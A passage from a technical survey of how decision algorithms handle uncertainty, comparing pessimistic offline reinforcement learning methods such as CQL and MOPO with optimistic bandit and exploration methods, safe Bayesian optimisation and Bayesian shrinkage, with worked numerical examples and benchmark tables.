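When decisions come in sequence, the Bellman backup for one action includes the estimated value of the next action, which may not appear in the data. If that estimate is too high, the error spreads back to the value estimates of earlier actions, and the policy learns to choose actions that lead to the overrated one.

BEAR and BRAC, two algorithms from 2019, prevent this by constraining the policy. BEAR first trains a model to imitate the behaviour policy, then keeps the new policy's actions within the range that this model produces. BRAC penalises the new policy according to its distance from the behaviour policy. The BRAC-v variant applies this penalty both when it estimates values and when it improves the policy. Kumar and colleagues object that many such methods are only as good as their imitation of the behaviour policy, which can be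 hard to learn when the data come from several sources.

Their own algorithm, *conservative Q-learning* or CQL, changes the value estimates and leaves the policy free. A *Q-value* is the estimated value of taking a given action in a given state and following the policy afterwards. CQL repeats these steps:

1. Fit the Q-values of recorded actions to their Bellman backups, as ordinary Q-learning does.
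2. In the same states, lower the Q-values of the actions that currently look best.
3. Raise the Q-values of the actions in the data.
4. Adjust the policy towards the actions with the highest resulting Q-values.

If the states and actions fit in a table, one round of these adjustments gives

Q(s, a) = backup − α [π(a|s)/π₀(a|s) − 1].

Suppose the data contain action 1 in 90% of cases and action 2 in 10%, while the learner's policy chooses each half the time. With α = 0.1, CQL raises its estimate of action 1's value by about 0.04 and lowers its estimate of action 2's by 0.4. CQL can therefore overrate a common action. Kumar and colleagues prove that the estimate of the policy's average value is still too low when α is large enough, and in this case it is too low by about 0.18. Omitting the third step would keep every Q-value below the truth, but the estimates would then be lower than necessary.

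CQL also turns out to be a distance method. Their Theorem 3.5 shows that, in the tabular case, it maximises the return estimated from the data minus a penalty proportional to

D(π, π₀) = Σ π(a|s) [π(a|s)/π₀(a|s) − 1],

averaged over the states that π visits. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) identifies this as the Pearson chi-squared divergence. It is 0 for a policy that copies the data. In the example it is 0.11 for always choosing action 1 and 9 for always choosing action 2. Always choosing an action that makes up 1% of the data gives 99, and an action that never occurs makes the penalty infinite. Total variation gives 0.99 for the 1% action and 1 for one that never occurs, so it hardly distinguishes rare from absent.

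The α required for CQL's lower bound falls as the dataset grows, so in principle the penalty can shrink toward zero. In practice, users tune α or let the program adjust it automatically, and neither method measures the learner's uncertainty.

Kumar and colleagues also compared CQL with ensembles, a common safeguard that involves training several Q-functions and using the lowest estimate. On three tasks, the ensembles and BEAR tended to predict higher returns than their policies earned, while CQL's predictions stayed below the actual returns. This is direct evidence for distrusting uncertainty estimates, though it concerns ensembles of value functions, which learn partly from their own predictions.

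### Penalising or stopping simulated experience

An ensemble can instead predict what happens next, which is an ordinary prediction problem with recorded answers. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, argued that uncertainty estimates work better there than for values. A learned model of the environment also lets a program practise situations that the data do not contain. MOPO works as follows:

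1. Train several neural networks on the recorded moves. Each predicts a normal distribution over the next state and reward.
2. Start from recorded states and use the networks to simulate short stretches of experience under the current policy.
3. Subtract λu(s, a) from each simulated reward, where u is the estimated uncertainty of the model.
4. Train the policy on a mixture of real and simulated experience with a standard learning algorithm, and repeat.

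If u is an upper bound on the model's error and λ is large enough, a policy's true return is at least its penalised return in simulation. Yu and colleagues use this to prove that the return of MOPO's policy is at least that of any other policy π, minus twice the total penalty π would incur in simulation. Jin and colleagues prove a similar bound for pessimistic value iteration.

The u that Yu and colleagues used does not meet the condition, and they say that it lacks theoretical guarantees. It is the largest standard deviation predicted by any network in the ensemble. A network's predicted standard deviation is meant to represent randomness in the outcome rather than disagreement between networks, so an action with random but well-understood outcomes could incur a large penalty. *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) notes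 that the original work tried only this estimator and that later researchers substituted others. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), methods of this type now typically use disagreement between the networks.

*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) used disagreement from the start. It trains four networks and measures the largest gap between any two of their predictions. If the gap exceeds a threshold, the algorithm labels that state and action unknown. A simulated robot that takes an unknown action enters a state called HALT, where it receives a large negative reward forever. MOPO's milder penalty lets a policy pass through uncertain states to reach a good one, which MOReL's HALT state prevents.

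With unlimited data, the bound on MOReL's loss depends on how soon the best policy would reach something unknown. If that happens at step T, the loss is at most 2γᵀ/(1 − γ) for rewards between −1 and 1. With γ = 0.99, the largest possible loss is 200, and the bound is 1.3 if the policy first reaches something unknown at step 500 and 181 if it does so at step 10.

The strongest argument for leaving the data comes from tasks whose goal nobody has demonstrated. Yu and colleagues took recordings of a simulated robot learning to run and changed the reward so that it had to jump as well. The best recorded episode scored 1,809 under the new reward, MOPO scored 4,017, and the best of the behaviour-constrained methods scored 1,070. Without its uncertainty penalty, MOPO still scored 2,971, so much of the gain came from having a model. In a second task, where a four-legged robot trained to run forwards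 had to run at an angle, the penalty raised the score from 14 to 2,531. BRAC-v, a behaviour-constrained method, scored 2,333 on that task, roughly as good as the best recording, so staying near the data did little harm when the new task resembled the old one.

### The first results on D4RL

Early studies used different datasets, which made their results hard to compare. *D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020) introduced a common set of tasks in robot movement, mazes, driving and manipulation. Programs learn the tasks from recorded data, and a simulator then measures how well their policies perform. Real-world testing would require new data for each policy, or statistical estimates that Fu and colleagues considered too unreliable.

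The most used part of D4RL has several datasets for each of three simulated robots, called halfcheetah, hopper and walker2d. "Random" data come from an untrained policy and "medium" data from a partly trained one. "Medium-replay" data contain everything recorded in training up to the medium level, and "medium-expert" data mix expert and weaker behaviour. Scores are scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert gets 100. Fu and colleagues expected that methods tied to the behaviour policy might fail on data with many poor episodes.

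Kidambi and colleagues collected the early scores for all three robots. Averaging them by type of data gives:

| Data | BEAR | BRAC-v | CQL | MOPO | MOReL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 14.6 | 15.1 | 17.7 | 19.9 | 38.8 |
| Medium | 51.0 | 52.8 | 68.5 | 29.4 | 71.8 |
| Medium-replay | 30.5 | 16.4 | 42.5 | 53.2 | 61.2 |
| Medium-expert | 63.3 | 41.4 | 90.7 | 43.9 | 85.9 |
| All | 39.8 | 31.4 | 54.9 | 36.6 | 64.4 |

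The two model-based methods did best on medium-replay data, which are varied and contain many mistakes. CQL did best on medium-expert data, where a learner mainly has to recognise the good half and copy it. MOPO was particularly bad at this. In the study by Yu and colleagues, it scored 24 on hopper's medium-expert data, while plain imitation scored 112. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) also describes MOPO as often failing to recover expert performance even when the dataset contains it.

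MOPO and MOReL both estimate uncertainty, but their scores differ more than those of MOReL and CQL, so the specific algorithm mattered more than its family. The scores were also not very stable. For hopper's medium data, Kidambi and colleagues list CQL at 86.6, while a version of the CQL paper gives 58.0.

CQL's clearest successes came in AntMaze, where a four-legged robot has to find its way through a maze by combining pieces of recorded journeys. Kumar and colleagues reported CQL scores between 15 and 61 on the four datasets from the larger mazes. Every other method they tested scored 0 on all four, except BEAR, which scored 8 on one. They did not test MOPO or MOReL on these mazes.

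They also reported large gains on data that mixed random and expert behaviour, such as a score of 92.5 on halfcheetah against 30.2 for the best behaviour-constrained method. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* later varied the mixture and found that CQL's performance fell as the random share rose. This fits the theory, because expert actions become rarer in the data, so their chi-squared penalty grows.

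### Newer methods on the same benchmark

In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026) compiled a more recent table to evaluate NEUBAY, an algorithm that averages over models without an uncertainty penalty. Six of the other methods in the table show how the two approaches now compare.

CQL is one of two that work by distance. The other, COMBO, applies CQL's adjustment to experience from a learned model and so avoids estimating uncertainty. EDAC takes the lowest of an ensemble of value estimates. MOPO and MOBILE both penalise uncertain simulated experience, but MOBILE measures uncertainty by how much the models disagree about an action's value. VIPO, a model-based method from 2025, has the highest average in the table. The averages by type of data are:

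| Data | CQL | COMBO | EDAC | MOPO | MOBILE | VIPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 14.0 | 21.2 | 23.4 | 25.9 | 29.7 | 32.0 |
| Medium | 62.8 | 77.8 | 86.7 | 73.3 | 89.6 | 93.6 |
| Medium-replay | 69.5 | 66.9 | 83.1 | 87.1 | 88.5 | 95.1 |
| Medium-expert | 100.3 | 101.5 | 110.6 | 95.1 | 112.0 | 113.6 |
| All | 61.6 | 66.8 | 76.0 | 70.3 | 80.0 | 83.6 |

CQL led MOPO by 18 points in 2020 and now trails it by 9. The later table uses a revised version of the datasets, so better algorithms explain only part of the change. CQL still leads MOPO on medium-expert data, but the newer uncertainty-based methods beat CQL on every type of data. EDAC's score shows that an ensemble of value functions can work well, contrary to what Kumar and colleagues' early tests suggested.

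VIPO was again the strongest of the established methods on NeoRL, a benchmark that uses the same three robots with data from less varied policies. It averaged 73.3, although distance methods might be expected to do better on such data because a learned model has little to learn from. Learned models do struggle in AntMaze. Ni and colleagues attribute this to narrow data, rare rewards and the difficulty of predicting a robot's contacts with the ground and walls.

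The prediction that better uncertainty estimates would overtake distance penalties has therefore largely come true for simulated robot movement. The comparison is somewhat unfair to distance methods, because the locomotion table includes no recent algorithm that constrains the policy directly. Ni and colleagues also tuned their settings by running policies in the true environment, which they note is common among the methods they compare. Buckman and colleagues had pointed out that such tuning breaks the rules of the offline problem. A hospital, for example, could not test twenty values of λ on its patients and keep the best. It would have to guess the settings, and the benchmark scores don't measure how well each method performs under that condition.

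### Designing proteins and materials

The choice between distance and uncertainty also arises when there is only one decision to make. A laboratory may have measured hundreds of proteins and want to propose a better one without running further experiments. Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues adapted the idea behind CQL to this problem in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2021). Their method trains a model to predict a design's score, with an extra step that targets the designs an optimiser would choose:

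1. Start from measured designs and change them in small steps, each of which raises the predicted score. The designs at the end of this climb are likely to be overrated.
2. Train the model to match the measured scores, while lowering its predictions for the designs from the climb relative to those for the measured designs.
3. After training, start from the best measured designs and make a similar climb of limited length to produce the final proposals.

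They reported that this outperformed a number of existing methods on protein sequences, superconducting materials, robot bodies and the weights of neural networks.

The method searches for overestimates by running the optimiser, so it does not need an estimate of u(x) for every possible protein. Limiting the climb is a second safeguard, because it keeps proposals fairly close to proteins the laboratory has measured. But training lowers accurate predictions as well as overestimates. If the best measured protein scores 6 and the model predicts 8 for a new variant, training pushes that prediction down whether the variant's true score is 8 or 2, and the laboratory can find out which only by measuring it.

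## The case for rewarding uncertainty when mistakes can be corrected

Overestimates do less harm when a laboratory can keep measuring proteins, because one experiment exposes the error. But if the model predicts 3 for a variant whose true score is 9, nobody makes the variant and the error goes uncorrected. Optimistic methods therefore score each option by an upper confidence bound, so that a little-known option can get another trial even when its estimate is low.

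A learner can lose a lot if it never corrects an underestimate. Suppose slot machine A pays 1 on 90% of plays, machine B pays 1 on 60%, and both otherwise pay nothing. A neutral learner tries each machine once, then always plays the one with the higher average. There is a 6% chance that A pays nothing on its first play and B pays 1. The learner then plays B forever, because B's average can never fall to 0 and A's stays at 0 without further plays. It earns 0.3 less per play on average than it would from A. Over 100,000 plays, this possibility adds 1,800 to the expected loss.

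A pessimist can get stuck on machine B even after machine A has succeeded. Suppose each machine's score is its success rate minus a penalty of 1/√n after n plays. If A has one success in one play, it scores 0, and if B has 60 successes in 100 plays, it scores 0.5. Each further play of B shrinks B's penalty and leaves A's unchanged.

### Deriving the bonus

The best-known optimistic rule is UCB1, which Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, proposed as a simpler variant of earlier methods. It adds a bonus to each machine's average, and the size of the bonus comes from Hoeffding's inequality. For n independent results between 0 and 1, the inequality gives

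P(average ≤ true value − a) ≤ exp(−2na²).

Auer and colleagues want this probability to be at most t⁻⁴ after t plays in total. Setting 2na² equal to 4 ln t gives a = √(2 ln t / n), so the rule is to play the machine with the highest

average + √(2 ln t / n).

In the general formula, u(x) is 1/√n and β is √(2 ln t), which rises from 3.0 after 100 plays to 4.8 after 100,000.

The proof uses the fourth power because the number of times a machine has been played depends on its earlier results, while Hoeffding's inequality applies only to a number fixed in advance. The proof therefore adds up the chance of failure over every possible pair of counts for the two machines. There are fewer than t² such pairs, so the total is of order t⁻², which has a finite sum over all t. The constant is somewhat arbitrary. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) uses √(3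 ln t / 2n), which corresponds to a failure probability of t⁻³.

Suppose A fails on its first play and B pays, the start that traps the neutral learner. UCB1 might then continue like this:

| Play | A's record | A's index | B's record | B's index | Machine played | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 of 1 | 1.18 | 1 of 1 | **2.18** | B | 1 |
| 4 | 0 of 1 | 1.48 | 2 of 2 | **2.05** | B | 0 |
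| 5 | 0 of 1 | **1.67** | 2 of 3 | 1.63 | A | 1 |
| 6 | 1 of 2 | **1.77** | 2 of 3 | 1.70 | A | 1 |

A's index rises from 1.18 to 1.67 without A being played, because ln t grows while n stays at 1. By play 5 it has overtaken B's, although A has never paid out. After play 6, each has paid out on 2 of 3 plays, and A's higher true rate will start to show in the results.

### How much exploration costs

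Auer and colleagues prove a limit on UCB1's total regret, the loss added up over all plays. If Δᵢ is the gap between machine i and the best machine, the expected total after n plays is at most

8 Σ (ln n / Δᵢ) + (1 + π²/3) Σ Δᵢ,

where the first sum covers only the machines that are worse than the best. UCB1 can play a worse machine only if at least one of these is true:

1. The best machine's average is too low by more than its bonus.
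2. The worse machine's average is too high by more than its bonus.
3. The worse machine's bonus is more than half the gap.

Hoeffding's inequality shows that the first two are rare. The third stops being true once the worse machine has been played 8 ln n / Δ² times, because its bonus is then too small to make up the difference between the machines. For A and B, the formula gives at most about 1,028 plays of B in 100,000, for a loss of at most about 308. The neutral learner loses at least 1,800.

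No learner can avoid this logarithmic growth. Lai and Robbins proved in 1985 that, in the long run, any rule which does well on every set of machines must play a worse machine at least about

ln n / kl(μᵢ, μ\*)

times. Here μᵢ and μ\* are the two machines' payout rates, and kl(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) is the KL divergence between them. "Doing well" means that plays of worse machines grow more slowly than any power of n.

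*Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) gives a proof that compares the real casino with a second one in which B is slightly better than A. The learner must play B often in the second casino, so it can neglect B in the real one only after ruling out the second. Each play of B makes the results about e^0.311 times less likely under the false hypothesis that the learner is in the second casino, since kl(0.6, 0.9) = 0.311. The learner must reduce that likelihood to around 1/n, which takes ln n / 0.311 plays of B. When n is 100,000, that is 37 plays, which lower the expected total reward by about 11.

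UCB1's bound, 308 here, therefore grows at the best possible rate but is about 28 times the lower bound. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi report that a later rule, KL-UCB, closes the gap for machines that pay 0 or 1 by building its confidence bounds from the KL divergence instead of Hoeffding's inequality. They also report that the chance of UCB losing a fixed share of all its plays shrinks only as a power of n, so very bad runs are more common than the logarithmic growth of its average loss suggests.

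A learner can also keep exploring without a bonus, by playing a random machine with a probability that falls over time. In tests on seven sets of machines, Auer and colleagues found that this method was almost always best if they tuned the rate at which the probability fell. However, they tuned it using the true gap between the best machine and the next, which a real learner would not know, and performance fell quickly when the rate was wrong. A version of UCB1 that adjusts the bonus to the observed variance usually did about as well without such tuning, though they could not prove a bound for it. These results favour optimism mainly because it needs less advance knowledge.

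### Thompson sampling

In 1933 William Thompson proposed a randomised rule for choosing between medical treatments. The learner keeps a posterior for each option, draws one value from each posterior and picks the option with the highest draw. An option with a wide posterior sometimes gets a very high draw, so it keeps getting trials until the data narrow its posterior.

Before play 5 in the table, A has failed once and B has paid twice in three plays. If every payout rate was equally likely at the start, Thompson sampling has a 20% chance of drawing a higher payout rate for A than for B, and therefore of playing A. UCB1 is certain to play A.

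When the posterior for an option is normal, a draw from it equals f(x) + z u(x), where z is a standard normal random number. This is the general formula with a β that changes at every choice and averages zero, so it penalises uncertainty half the time. The method still explores because it picks the option with the highest draw, and options with large u(x) produce the most extreme draws.

It took almost eighty years to prove that Thompson sampling performs well. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi cite the first logarithmic regret bound, from 2012, and a result from the same year that it does essentially as well as UCB. Thompson sampling needs no choice of β and makes prior knowledge easy to include, but the learner must be able to sample from a posterior, which is often impractical for complicated models.

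### Optimism about a learned function

UCB1 has to try every option at least once, which is impractical when the options are a million proteins. *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting* (Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues, 2009) introduced GP-UCB, which uses each trial to learn about similar options as well. It models the true objective as a *Gaussian process*, a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any set of points are jointly normal. A *kernel* specifies how strongly the values at two points are correlated.

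Suppose the prior standard deviation is 1 everywhere and the measurement noise has variance 0.1. One measurement cuts the standard deviation to 0.51 at a point whose correlation with the measured point is 0.9, but leaves it above 0.99 at a point whose correlation is 0.1.

GP-UCB then measures the x with the highest

μ(x) + √β σ(x),

where μ and σ are the posterior mean and standard deviation. (The square root is a convention; √β here plays the part of β in the general formula.) Srinivas and colleagues contrast this with two simpler rules. Choosing the highest μ tends to get stuck on a minor peak, and choosing the highest σ wastes measurements on regions that are clearly poor.

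For a finite set of options and a function drawn from the assumed Gaussian process, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ the total regret after T measurements is at most

√(C T β γ),

where C depends only on the noise and β takes its value at step T. The number γ is the *maximum information gain*, the most that any T measurements could reveal about the function. The proof links regret to learning:

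1. With a large enough β, every true value lies within √β σ(x) of its estimate.
2. The chosen point has the highest upper bound, so that bound is at least the value of the best point. The loss on this measurement is therefore at most 2√β σ(x).
3. The measurement yields information equal to ½ ln(1 + σ²(x)/s²), where s² is the noise variance. A large possible loss thus comes with a large gain in information.
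4. The total information cannot exceed γ, so the learner cannot keep making large mistakes.

The bound is useful if γ grows slowly. For linear functions of d variables, γ grows as d ln T. For the very smooth functions that the popular squared exponential kernel describes, it grows as (ln T)^(d+1), so the average loss per measurement tends to zero. Rougher functions take more measurements to learn because each measurement reveals less about distant points. *On Information Gain and Regret Bounds in Gaussian Process Bandits* (2020) lists regret bounds of the same order for Thompson sampling in this setting.

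In practice the theoretical bonus is too large, as the theoretical penalty was for pessimists. With 1,000 options and δ = 0.1, the formula adds 4.4 standard deviations at the first step and 6.9 at the thousandth. Srinivas and colleagues got better results after dividing β by 5, which reduces the bonus at the thousandth step to 3.1. When they looked for the warmest of 46 temperature sensors in an office and the most congested of 357 points on a Californian motorway, GP-UCB did about as well as the best existing heuristics, which had no comparable guarantee.

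Optimism can also fail when trying one option gives information about others, a problem that doesn't arise with separate slot machines. A diagnostic test might reveal which of two drugs will work, yet be worth less to the patient than either drug. An optimistic algorithm never orders the test, because the test's upper bound is below those of both drugs. The uncertainty bonus in that bound depends on uncertainty about the test's own payoff and ignores what the test would reveal about the drugs. *The End of Optimism?* (Lattimore and Szepesvári) proves that when rewards are a linear function of known features, no algorithm based on optimism or Thompson sampling achieves the best long-run rate of regret, and that such algorithms can be arbitrarily far from it even in very simple problems.

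### Learning how a system moves

A robot cannot measure any state it likes, since it has to get there first. In Sukhija, Treven and colleagues (2023), in *Optimistic Active Exploration of Dynamical Systems*, the aim is to learn how a system responds everywhere it can reach, so that the model will serve for later tasks. Their algorithm, OPAX, repeats four steps:

1. Fit a model that gives, for each state and action, a predicted next state and a standard deviation for the model's ignorance.
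2. Give each simulated step a reward of ln(1 + σ²/s²), summed over the dimensions of the state, where σ² is the model's epistemic variance and s² is the noise variance.
3. Plan a policy that maximises this reward. The planner may also choose the next state, anywhere within the model's confidence bounds.
4. Run the policy on the real system and add the results to the data.

The third step is optimistic in another sense, because the planner assumes that the system will move in whichever plausible way leads to the most informative states. If that assumption is wrong, the robot ends up somewhere unexpected and the data correct the model. Sukhija and colleagues prove that, for Gaussian process models with suitably smooth kernels, ignorance shrinks to zero throughout the reachable region.

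The simulated tasks used to test OPAX included swinging up a pendulum and moving blocks with a robot arm. Exploring at random worked much worse than exploring where the model was uncertain, and never solved a task in which a car must build up momentum to climb a hill. OPAX matched an optimistic algorithm on the tasks that algorithm was trained for, and did far better on other tasks. Its advantage over planning with the model's average prediction was usually small. The experiments therefore support the uncertainty reward more strongly than the optimistic planner.

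The planner also needs a lot of computation. The robot-arm task has 58 state dimensions and 4 action dimensions, so the planner must choose 62 numbers at each step instead of 4. A newer method, SOMBRL (Sukhija, Sferrazza and colleagues, 2025), avoids this extra computation by planning with the average prediction and adding λσ to each simulated reward. This is almost exactly MOPO with the sign reversed. With λ = 0 the learner pursues only the task, and with a very large λ it only explores.

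Under assumptions like those for GP-UCB, a large enough λ makes every policy's score an upper bound on its true return. The average regret per attempt then tends to zero if the dynamics are smooth enough. On a real radio-controlled car, SOMBRL learned a fast parking manoeuvre in 20 attempts, achieving better final performance than the previous best method with less data. Its developers know of no earlier demonstration of optimistic exploration with deep learned models on real hardware.

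This guarantee holds only if the car behaves the same way throughout. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Control under Time-Varying Dynamics* (2026) extends the analysis to systems that change during learning. As tyres wear, for example, old data becomes misleading, so the model's uncertainty may need to be higher than the number of observations alone would justify.

### Disagreement and the noisy television

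Some programs explore by seeking out whatever their model predicts badly. In a maze, such a program stays in each corridor until it can predict the view, then moves on. If the maze contains a television showing random static, the program stays in front of the screen because it can never predict the next frame. This is called the *noisy TV problem*, and it arises when a learner treats every prediction error as something to learn from.

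The usual reply is to reward epistemic uncertainty alone. Suppose each frame of static is all black or all white with equal probability. A perfect model predicts 0.5 every time, so its average squared error stays at 0.25 however many frames it is trained on. But if several models each estimate the probability from their own 100 frames, the variance between their estimates is about 0.0025, and with 10,000 frames each it falls to about 0.000025. A reward for disagreement between models therefore fades as their estimates converge on 0.5.

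OPAX applies the same idea through the ratio of epistemic variance to noise variance, σ²/s². If the epistemic variance is 1, the reward for a step is 0.69 when the noise variance is also 1, and 0.01 when it is 100. The learner is equally ignorant in both cases, but it would learn much less from a single observation in the noisier one.

A careless measure of disagreement can still include randomness. Sukhija and colleagues criticise a method that compares the models' predictions of whole trajectories, because random disturbances can drive two simulated trajectories apart even when the models agree about every step. That method therefore suits only systems with little randomness. A bonus based on visit counts has a different problem. It never shrinks if the program treats every pattern of static as a new situation, because each pattern has no earlier visits.

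Mistaking noise for ignorance can do more harm when an agent is rewarded for uncertainty, because the agent may watch a noisy television indefinitely. MOPO's original penalty could also count noise as ignorance, but the agent would then only avoid a harmless television.

### Which errors correct themselves

The argument for rewarding uncertainty assumes that trying an option reveals any error in its estimated value. If a program selects essays by a learned score and nobody grades them, an overrated essay keeps its score and its uncertainty bonus, so the program selects it again. Exploration bonuses in preference learning also depend on someone rating the new answers. Even when trials do reveal an error, they can reveal it late, since a drug whose side effects take ten years to appear can produce hundreds of good results first.

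The learner also needs enough future choices to use what it finds. Suppose a trial reduces immediate reward by 1 and has a 10% chance of revealing an option that is better by 0.5. The expected gain is 0.05 per later choice, so the trial increases expected total reward only if there are more than 20 later choices.

Above all, the mistake must be survivable. In programs that play Go by simulating games, an early success for methods derived from UCB, a bad trial wastes only computing time. But if a trial destroys a robot, there are no later trials in which to use what was learned. UCB1's guarantee assumes that every result lies between 0 and 1. If one play could lose 1,000, the guarantee would still hold after rescaling, but the main term of its bound, which grows with the square of the range, would be about a million times larger.

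*On applications of epistemic uncertainty in decision-making* (Tigas, 2023) uses uncertainty as both a penalty and a bonus for this reason. Half of the thesis uses a model's uncertainty to make self-driving cars safer in unfamiliar conditions, and the other half uses it to select informative experiments, such as interventions on gene networks.

### Exploring within safe limits

Both signs can also appear in one algorithm. SafeOpt, which *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) traces to work by Sui and colleagues, searches for the best setting of a machine while trying never to test a dangerous one. Researchers have used it and its variants to tune robot controllers and deep brain stimulation. A version in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) has separate models for performance and safety. It starts from at least one setting known to be safe and works as follows:

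1. Compute lower and upper confidence bounds for performance and safety at every setting.
2. Certify a setting as safe only if the lower bounds on safety guarantee it, given a limit L on how fast safety can change between settings.
3. Among the safe settings, find those that might be best, meaning that their upper bound on performance exceeds the highest lower bound.
4. Find the safe settings that might extend the safe region, by checking what a measurement equal to their upper bound on safety would certify.
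5. Test whichever of these candidates is the most uncertain, and repeat.

Suppose a drone has settings numbered 1 to 6. Each setting's safety score must be above 0, and the scores of neighbouring settings differ by at most 1. Setting 3 has an estimated score of 2.0 with a margin of 0.5, so its lower bound is 1.5. Settings 2 and 4 must then score at least 0.5, so they are safe to test. Setting 5 could score as low as −0.5, so it should not be tested.

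Performance is between 4.8 and 5.2 for setting 3, between 3.5 and 4.5 for setting 2, and between 3.7 and 5.7 for setting 4. Setting 2 cannot be the best, but setting 4 might be because of its high upper bound, and it is the most uncertain. The algorithm therefore tests setting 4, which its lower bound on safety permits, and finds a safety score of 1.8 with a margin of 0.2. The new lower bound of 1.6 certifies setting 5 with a safety score of at least 0.6, while setting 6 remains off limits.

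This caution means SafeOpt may never reach a better safe region beyond a dangerous one. Its safety guarantee also depends on the model, since *Safe Bayesian Optimization for Complex Control Systems via Additive Gaussian Processes* (2024) notes that the confidence bounds rely on the choice of kernel, its calibration and the assumptions about noise. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* addresses this with a variant that needs fewer of these assumptions and bases its safety on the limit on how fast the function can change.

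*Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems* (2024) relaxes the requirement instead. It uses the upper bound to decide what counts as safe, which lets the search move between separate safe regions. According to the paper, this is acceptable only when the required probability of safety is below one half. With a bonus of one standard deviation, a setting could pass with a 16% chance of being safe. That risk may be acceptable for a soft robot that can bump into things, but not for a drone.

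*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) applies the cautious approach to whole policies. The method draws a finite set of models of the system's dynamics and requires a policy to satisfy the safety constraints in all of them. If nine sampled models predict that a robot will stay upright and the tenth predicts a fall, the method rejects the policy. A constraint on epistemic uncertainty drives exploration, so the objective needs no exploration bonus. Under regularity conditions, Vignola and colleagues prove that learning stays safe with high probability and reaches a near-optimal policy after a finite number of samples. Their tests included real robots.

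## The case for averaging over models and adding no term

SafeOpt and related methods use one confidence bound for caution and another for exploration. Bayesians would get both from a single calculation, by averaging each option's value over the posterior and leaving β at zero.

### Correcting estimates with a prior

Suppose the true values of the options follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s. If option x has an estimate f(x) with standard error u(x), its average value over the posterior is

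f(x) + w(x) [m − f(x)], where w(x) = u(x)² / [s² + u(x)²].

The estimate moves a fraction w of the way towards the prior mean. Statisticians call this *shrinkage*. A precise estimate barely moves, and one whose standard error equals s moves halfway.

If the prior is right, shrinkage removes the optimiser's curse. Among all options with a given estimate and standard error, the average true value equals the corrected value. Choosing the highest corrected value uses no information beyond the estimates, so it adds no bias. In the earlier example of 100 options with a reliability of 0.75, w is 0.25, so shrinkage reduces the winner's apparent lead of 5.0 over the average option to its true lead of about 3.8. The formula doesn't depend on the number of options, whereas a confidence margin has to widen as more options are searched.

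The prior can come partly from the data. Smith and Winkler use a hierarchical model, in which the mean and spread of the true values are unknown. Suppose a company's past experiments had standard errors of 1 and their estimates had a variance of 1.25. Noise accounts for 1 of the 1.25, leaving about 0.25 for real differences. A new estimate should therefore shrink 80% of the way toward the mean.

In the example of options A, B and C, a prior standard deviation of 1 gives w = 0.04 for A, 0.5 for B and 0.8 for C. The corrected values then depend on the prior mean:

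| Option | f(x) | u(x) | Prior mean 4 | Prior mean 5 | Prior mean 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.0 | 0.2 | **4.96** | 5.00 | 5.04 |
| B | 5.5 | 1.0 | 4.75 | **5.25** | 5.75 |
| C | 5.2 | 2.0 | 4.24 | 5.04 | **5.84** |

Shrinkage works like pessimism when the prior mean is 4, so A wins, and like optimism when it is 6, so C wins. The winning option changes at prior means of about 4.46 and 5.7. More uncertainty about an option lowers its score if its estimate is above the prior mean and raises its score if its estimate is below.

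Unlike a penalty, shrinkage cannot move an estimate past the prior mean. If the prior mean is 4 and C's estimate is above 4, C's corrected value cannot fall below 4, however few trials it has had. Subtracting one standard error gives C a score of 3.2, which is too low for a Bayesian with this prior.

### Caution without a penalty

For someone who fears a disaster, the Bayesian answer is to include the disaster in the true objective, because corrected values alone would not address that fear. In the original example, the chance of a value below 4 was 27% for C, 7% for B and almost zero for A. If any value below 4 brings an extra loss of 10, the expected values become 5.0 for A, about 4.8 for B and about 2.5 for C. The neutral rule now picks A.

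The choice is cautious because of the stakes, and the calculation would be the same if C's 27% came from known odds. If the extra loss were below about 7.5, B would still be the best choice, so the decision-maker has to say how bad the disaster is, a judgement that choosing a negative β leaves implicit.

### The value of information

Curiosity matters when one decision can inform the next. *The Gittins Index* (Scully and Terenin, 2025) gives an example with three boxes. The first is open and holds a prize of 10. The second is equally likely to hold 14 or nothing, and the third has a one-in-five chance of holding 18 and is otherwise empty. Opening a closed box costs 1, and the player can keep only one prize.

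The closed boxes hold 7 and 3.6 on average, but opening one is still worthwhile because the player can fall back on the 10. Opening the second box and then stopping yields 11 on average, and doing the same with the third yields 10.6. The best plan is to open the third box first, and the second only if the third is empty. This yields 11.4, against 11.3 for the reverse order. A player who looked only one step ahead would open the second box first, because 11 is more than 10.6.

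The same reasoning covers options with unknown odds if the posterior counts as part of the current state. This gives a *Bayes-adaptive decision process*, which works as follows:

1. The state combines the physical situation with the posterior.
2. Each action brings a reward and a result, and the result updates the posterior.
3. Working backwards from the last decision, the agent finds the action with the highest expected total reward in every state.

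Suppose one slot machine is known to pay 1 on 60% of plays. Another has an unknown payout rate, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, so it pays 0.5 on average. With two plays left, trying the unknown machine first earns 0.5 at once. If it pays, its average rises to 2/3 and the agent plays it again. If it does not, the agent goes back to the known machine. The expected total is 0.5 + ½ × 0.67 + ½ × 0.6, or 1.13. Longer sequences take more arithmetic but follow the same pattern:

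| Plays left | Known machine throughout | Unknown machine first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | **0.60** | 0.50 |
| 2 | **1.20** | 1.13 |
| 3 | **1.80** | 1.78 |
| 4 | 2.40 | **2.43** |

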